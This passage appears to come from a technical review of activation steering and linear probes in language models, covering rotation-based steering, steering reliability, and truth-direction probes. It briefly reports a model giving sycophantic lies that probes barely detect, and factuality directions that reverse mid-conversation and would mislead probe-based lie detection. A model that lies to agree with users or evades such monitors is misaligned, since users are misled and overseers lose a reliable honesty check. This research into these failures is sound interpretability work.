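| Rotation towards the concept by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering, then multiplying the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of sentiment data. They steered the residual stream at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, with target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For methods with a single setting for all tokens, they searched for the setting that gave the target cosine on average. They measured the intended behaviour, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 general-knowledge questions. These measurements are evidence about how the downstream map responds to steered activations, but they don't measure the shape of the activation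 manifold.

The design relies on an identity. If c is an activation's cosine with v, it can be written as

h = ‖h‖(cv + √(1 − c²) · u)

Adding αv changes only the component along v, so the result stays in the plane of v and u, with the same component along u. Only one direction on that side of the plane has cosine c′ with v, namely c′v + √(1 − c′²) · u. If α is chosen for each token to reach cosine c′, addition therefore gives the same direction as spherical steering. If the result is then rescaled to length ‖h‖, the two operations are identical.

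Without rescaling, matched addition multiplies the activation's length by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − c′²), where c is the activation's initial cosine with the concept and c′ is the target cosine. An activation that starts perpendicular to the concept becomes 5% longer at a target cosine of 0.3, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7. Comparing matched addition with spherical steering therefore isolates the effect of length.

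### What the length contributes

At low targets, the two methods performed similarly. At high targets, spherical steering caused much higher perplexity and lost more general knowledge, so keeping the length made things worse. The sweep over β shows how this depends on strength. The table compares spherical steering at the original length with the same steering at β = 1.2. Perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the task score is the change in percentage points:

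| Target cosine | Turn from perpendicular | Perplexity: original length | Perplexity: 20% longer | Task score: original length | Task score: 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Most of the benefit is already present at a cosine of 0.3, where the extra length makes almost no difference. At 0.7, the longer activations had the lowest perplexity in all 70 test splits, but a model at 84 times its normal perplexity is hardly more useful than one at 152 times. The extra length therefore matters most at strengths that people should avoid. The 70-billion-parameter model was even more sensitive to strong rotations, and its perplexity reached 19 times its normal level at a cosine of 0.5.

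### What the distribution of angles contributes

Among the methods with one setting for all tokens, rescaling after addition made little difference at any strength. Rotation by a fixed angle did much worse than rescaled addition at high targets, even though both preserve activation length and gave the same average cosine. The difference must come from how much they turn each token's activation. Addition with a fixed coefficient turns long activations less than short ones, while a fixed rotation turns them all by the same angle unless they reach the concept direction first.

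The first few tokens of a text may partly explain why length mattered so little here and so much when every token had the same target. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation is often much longer than the rest. Adding a steering vector with a fixed coefficient barely changes that activation's direction or length, whereas spherical steering and matched addition turn it all the way to the target. Repeating the comparisons without steering the first few tokens would test this explanation.

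Aparin and Gaintseva also tested the shortest turn by moving the spherical steering result sideways, keeping its length and its cosine with the concept. Turning the part perpendicular to v by 0.2 radians (11°) raised perplexity by 22–23% and lowered general-knowledge accuracy by a little over one percentage point. Angular Steering also departs from the shortest path in this way, because it rotates in a fixed plane. In the earlier example, its result was 18° away by the same measure.

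The sideways moves raised perplexity by 32–43% along the directions in which activations vary most, compared with 15–21% along random ones. This supports COAST's assumption that disturbing such high-variance directions is especially harmful, although each range comes from only two combinations of model and dataset.

### Geometry or dose

Keeping the activation's length constant, the main geometric feature of rotation, brought no clear benefit in any of these comparisons and did harm at high strengths. Taking the shortest path towards the concept does seem to help, but this benefit isn't specific to rotation, because ordinary addition followed by normalization takes the same path.

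Rotation gives better control over steering strength than addition does. An angle has the same meaning in every model and layer, while the coefficient that addition needs to reach a given cosine depends heavily on the length of the activations. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of coefficients for Gemma than for the other models. The refinements to Angular Steering also control steering strength. The adaptive version skips some tokens, Selective Steering skips some layers, and the scaled targets in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments barely move activations unrelated to the concept. All three can be combined with addition.

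Fixed rotation did worse than addition with a fixed coefficient, so giving every token the same angle does not always help. At high strength, matched addition gave the best trade-offs, controlling each token's angle but letting its length grow. These results come mainly from one layer per model and fairly simple concepts, so the best balance between angle and length could differ in other settings.

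### Leaving the curve without leaving the sphere

Rotation keeps an activation on a sphere but can still move it off a concept manifold. In the weekday example, the circle has radius 10 and activations have length 100. Rotating Monday's activation towards the tangent, through an arc as long as the one from Monday to Tuesday, leaves it 3.42 from the circle, almost as far as a straight step of the same length along the tangent.

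Rotation in the right plane can follow the weekdays exactly. Rotating an activation by 51.4° in the weekday plane sends Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, without changing anything outside that plane. A single matrix therefore moves every weekday forward by one day, which no single added vector can do. The rotation has to be relative to the activation's current angle, because setting every activation to the same angle would send every day to the same place.

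Angular Steering bases its second axis on how a difference-of-means vector changes from layer to layer, not on how activations move as the concept's value changes, and the two may be unrelated. To find the weekday plane, researchers would need activations for several days, as they do to fit a curve.

Rotating in one plane is also not enough for more complicated shapes. On the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's representation of numbers, increasing a number by one would require rotating by a different angle in each of four planes and moving a step along a straight line.

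## Whether a direction holds on unfamiliar inputs

An activation can be far from the examples used to fit a direction for two reasons. Steering with a large coefficient can push it to a point that no ordinary text produces, or the input can be so unusual that its natural activation already lies on a distant part of the manifold. On the weekday circle, a long tangent step from Monday ends outside the circle. Thursday's activation is on the circle, but "later" points in nearly the opposite direction there. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists these as separate explanations for failed steering. An unusual input is harder to notice because a test for unnatural activations would not detect it.

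### Reliability on familiar inputs

Directions also fail on some inputs like those used to fit them, and that failure rate is the baseline for judging failures on unfamiliar inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a steering vector's effect varied widely across inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Part of the variation came from the models' bias toward certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Many vectors still worked after reasonable changes to the prompt, but the vectors for several concepts did not. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the model behaved similarly on the old and new prompts.

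*Understanding Unreliability* studies why steering is unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each steering vector came from 250 pairs of prompts with opposite answers. On 500 other prompts from the same dataset, steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two measurements of the training activations predicted on which datasets steering would work well.

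Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Individual differences were about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, because the differences partly cancelled when averaged. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, the average cosine would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets, which corresponds to an angle of about 60° from the steering vector, and below 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

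The other predictor is the discriminability index,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions along the steering vector of activations with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. A trained classifier is a poorer guide. In the thesis, trained linear classifiers separated the two groups almost completely even for datasets that steered badly. But it measured this on the 1,000 activations used for training, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

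*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens instead. If the lens already gives the right next token at some layer, steering should work there. Across 24 two-answer concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with accuracy near zero, which hardly steer at all. Among concepts with accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

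A linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. Billa therefore goes too far in calling a concept "nonlinearly encoded" at layers where a small trained network detects it but the logit lens doesn't. The logit lens uses a matrix suited to the last layer, so it can miss a concept that has a linear direction at an earlier layer. The method predicts which concepts and layers to steer, but not which new inputs the steering vector will work on.

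### Truth in different domains

Truthfulness is a good test of transfer because statements on any subject can be true or false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user, the AUROC was about 0.55, barely above chance.

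A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that a probe trained on only one domain may miss it. Two domains may therefore share a direction even if a probe trained on one does poorly on the other.

The joint probe is weaker evidence for a single representation of truth. Suppose true and false statements differ only along u₁ in one domain and only along a perpendicular direction u₂ in another. A probe along u₁ is at chance in the second domain, but a probe along u₁ + u₂ classifies both perfectly. Testing on a domain left out of training would expose this, because a sum of separate directions from the training domains need not work in a new one. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the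 general direction made its answers slightly worse. Later layers may therefore not use the general direction, even though a probe along it can classify statements across domains.

To predict transfer between probes w₁ and w₂, they use a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is partly expected, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test activations. If w₂ classifies those activations correctly and the scores from w₁ closely follow, w₁ must do well too. Fitting w₂ also requires labelled examples from the new domain, which could be used to measure transfer directly. Still, the comparison shows that ordinary cosines can be misleading. These activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions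 out of 8,192, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give similar scores.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports cosines of at most 0.154 between hallucination directions from different datasets and calls the directions nearly orthogonal. The same caution applies here, because random directions in that space would average 0.013, and the largest reported cosine is about twelve times that.

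*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure for correctness. Probes trained on the TruthfulQA benchmark scored 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets. Refitting the probes on each dataset recovered the signal, so the information was present, but in a different direction. Fitting probes on more than one dataset improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but by at most 5.2 points in GPT-2 models.

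### Directions that reverse

A direction can also be consistently wrong. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated versions of the same statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

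This resembles the weekday tangent, which also turns round, but straight directions can produce it too. Suppose the early layers represent whether a subject and predicate belong together along u, and whether the sentence contains "not" along n:

h = a·u + b·n

Here a is 1 for "Paris" with "France" and −1 for "Paris" with "Japan", and b is 1 for a negated sentence and 0 otherwise. In affirmative sentences, a is also the truth value, so a truth probe trained on them learns u. In negated sentences the truth value is −a, so the probe gets every one wrong even though neither direction has moved. Later layers could combine a and b into a direction for truth, which would fit the improvement in the middle layers.

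Conversations can also cause reversals. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B from yes-or-no answers to general questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the direction. They refitted it with opposite-day examples so that it would separate factual from non-factual answers with or without that instruction.

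The new direction still reversed during a conversation about the model's consciousness, but only for questions on that topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" General science questions stayed on their correct sides. Replaying a conversation from another model was enough to cause the reversal. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect.

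The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36%, and after a conversation about chakras, its accuracy on that topic fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The direction may therefore have stayed the same while the activations for certain answers moved along it. In that case, the direction represents which answer fits the current role and was mislabeled "factuality". The result would not be evidence of curvature, but the direction would still mislead anyone using it as a lie detector.

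Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They steered at a different token position from the one they probed, so the two reversals may have different causes.

### Vectors that agree on some inputs and not on others

The data used to find a steering vector may not determine how it behaves elsewhere. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a version of this using the Jacobian J of the token scores. If Jv₀ = 0, then

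J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, to first order. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever J has a null space, meaning a set of directions that it maps to zero.

Their definition of equivalence covers all prompts, but the Jacobian J depends on the prompt, so the two vectors are interchangeable everywhere only if every prompt's Jacobian maps v₀ to zero. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, with J = (1, 0) on the training prompts and J = (1, 1) on some new ones. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −2) both raise the output by 1 on the training prompts, so no test on those prompts can distinguish them. On the new prompts, the first still raises the output by 1, but the second lowers it by 1.

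Using more varied prompts can rule out more candidates for v₀. A difference-of-means vector has a further weakness because it isn't selected for its effect on outputs. If the formal examples in a dataset are also longer, the vector contains a component for length, which may have no effect on outputs for the training prompts but change them for other prompts.

The experiments support the theorem less well than the abstract suggests. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to v, text classifiers mostly scored the outputs about the same. But in Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed the token scores 85–105% as much as steering with v did, so these vectors were clearly not in the null space, and the classifiers did not detect the change. The test on new topics and genres also doesn't settle whether equivalence holds under a shift, because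 for truthfulness and agreeableness, the two vectors' effects already differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind of prompt, far above the 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath count as negligible.

*Understanding Unreliability* provides better evidence by comparing vectors trained on the same datasets with seven prompt styles. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar and they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual inputs agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt styles, so vectors with similar average effects can still move different inputs.

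### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain this variation without curved concepts. Every concept keeps a fixed direction aᵢ, but the directions overlap, as they must once there are more concepts than dimensions. The difference between an activation and one that expresses the target concept is a sum over many concepts:

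v_d = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

The line along v_d is the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector has one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part can help the target concept or its competitors. Gao and colleagues call the range of perpendicular directions that help the target concept a sensitive sector. v_d doesn't determine this sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 1) could be one unit of each coordinate direction or √2 units of a single diagonal concept.

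Steering can be unpredictable even when directions are straight, if they overlap. Suppose a concept appears in the output once its score passes that of its strongest competitor, which starts 2 points ahead, and steering raises the concept's score by 1 for each unit of α. If the competitor's score stays the same, the concept appears at α = 2. In another text, the main competitor overlaps with the steering vector and gains 0.8 per unit, so the concept appears only at α = 10. If the competitor gains more than 1 per unit, the concept never appears. The required α varies in this way even though the vector changes each score by the same amount in every text and the map from activations to scores is flat.

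Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Shrinking the perpendicular part of the steering vector made the concept appear later and kept the text coherent for longer, as they predicted. But it also shortened the whole step, which could cause both effects even without a cylindrical structure. They then mapped the loss around the axis for individual prompts and found stable regions of high and low loss. Almost any smooth loss would look like this close to the axis, because it slopes down on one side and up on the other.

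Another test found almost no correlation (−0.034) between how similar two prompts' difference vectors were and how close together the coefficients were at which the concept first appeared for each prompt. The hypothesis predicts this result, but noise or a curved downstream map could also produce a correlation near zero. The hypothesis therefore remains possible but is not established. It is mainly useful as a rival explanation, because it means that a direction's failure on new inputs does not by itself show that the manifold is curved.

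### Telling overlap from curvature

Fixed directions make a prediction that curved surfaces generally break. Take two concepts, change each one alone, then change both together. If the directions are fixed, the changes in the activation add up exactly, however much the directions overlap:

h(a′, b′) − h(a′, b) − h(a, b′) + h(a, b) = 0

Here a and b are the original values, and a′ and b′ are the new ones. The four texts should differ only in these values, and researchers should record the residual stream before normalization, which would distort the sums. They also need to know how large the left side would be from noise alone. Sarfati and colleagues' result for the mean and standard deviation of a list of numbers fails this test because the two displacements did not add.

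A nonzero result could also mean that the model has an additional straight feature for the combination, such as a later direction for truth in the negation example. Concepts with many values, such as dates or temperatures, allow a finer test. On a smooth curved surface, halving both changes cuts the left side to about a quarter. A feature that switches on at a threshold would instead produce a jump or a corner.

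For a single ordered concept, researchers can hold the rest of the text fixed and compare the direction of one small step at different values. Curvature should make the direction turn steadily as the value changes, as it does around the weekday circle, while overlap should cause no turn because the rest of the text is the same.

These comparisons concern the manifold. To test the downstream map, researchers can add two steering vectors to the same activation, separately and then together, and check whether the combined change in the score difference between two fixed tokens equals the sum of the separate changes. Normalization will cause some deviation from that sum, which they can estimate by holding the normalization denominators constant.

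### Checks before trusting a direction

Someone who only wants to use a direction doesn't need to know why it might fail. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on probes for questions that lack needed information, sets out a good basic procedure. It trains a probe on each domain and tests it on every other, then trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. It chooses the layer from the training data alone, since choosing it by test results could hide a failure like the one with negation. Before drawing strong conclusions from the angle between two domains' directions, it compares that angle with the angle between directions from two halves of one domain.

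Randomly splitting a dataset leaves the same accidental cues in the training and test sets. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tests whether a direction relies on such a cue by weakening, removing or reversing the link between the cue and the label while keeping the proportion of each label the same. A direction that relies on the cue should perform worse as the link weakens.

For steering, the share of inputs that move the wrong way is more informative than the average effect. Fitting several vectors from different prompts and applying each to the new inputs also helps. If vectors that did equally well in training disagree on these inputs, the training data did not determine what the direction should do there.

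Checking whether a direction still holds in a long conversation requires questions with known answers about the topic under discussion. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the direction still classified general knowledge questions correctly after it had reversed for questions about the topic, so testing only general knowledge would have missed the reversal.
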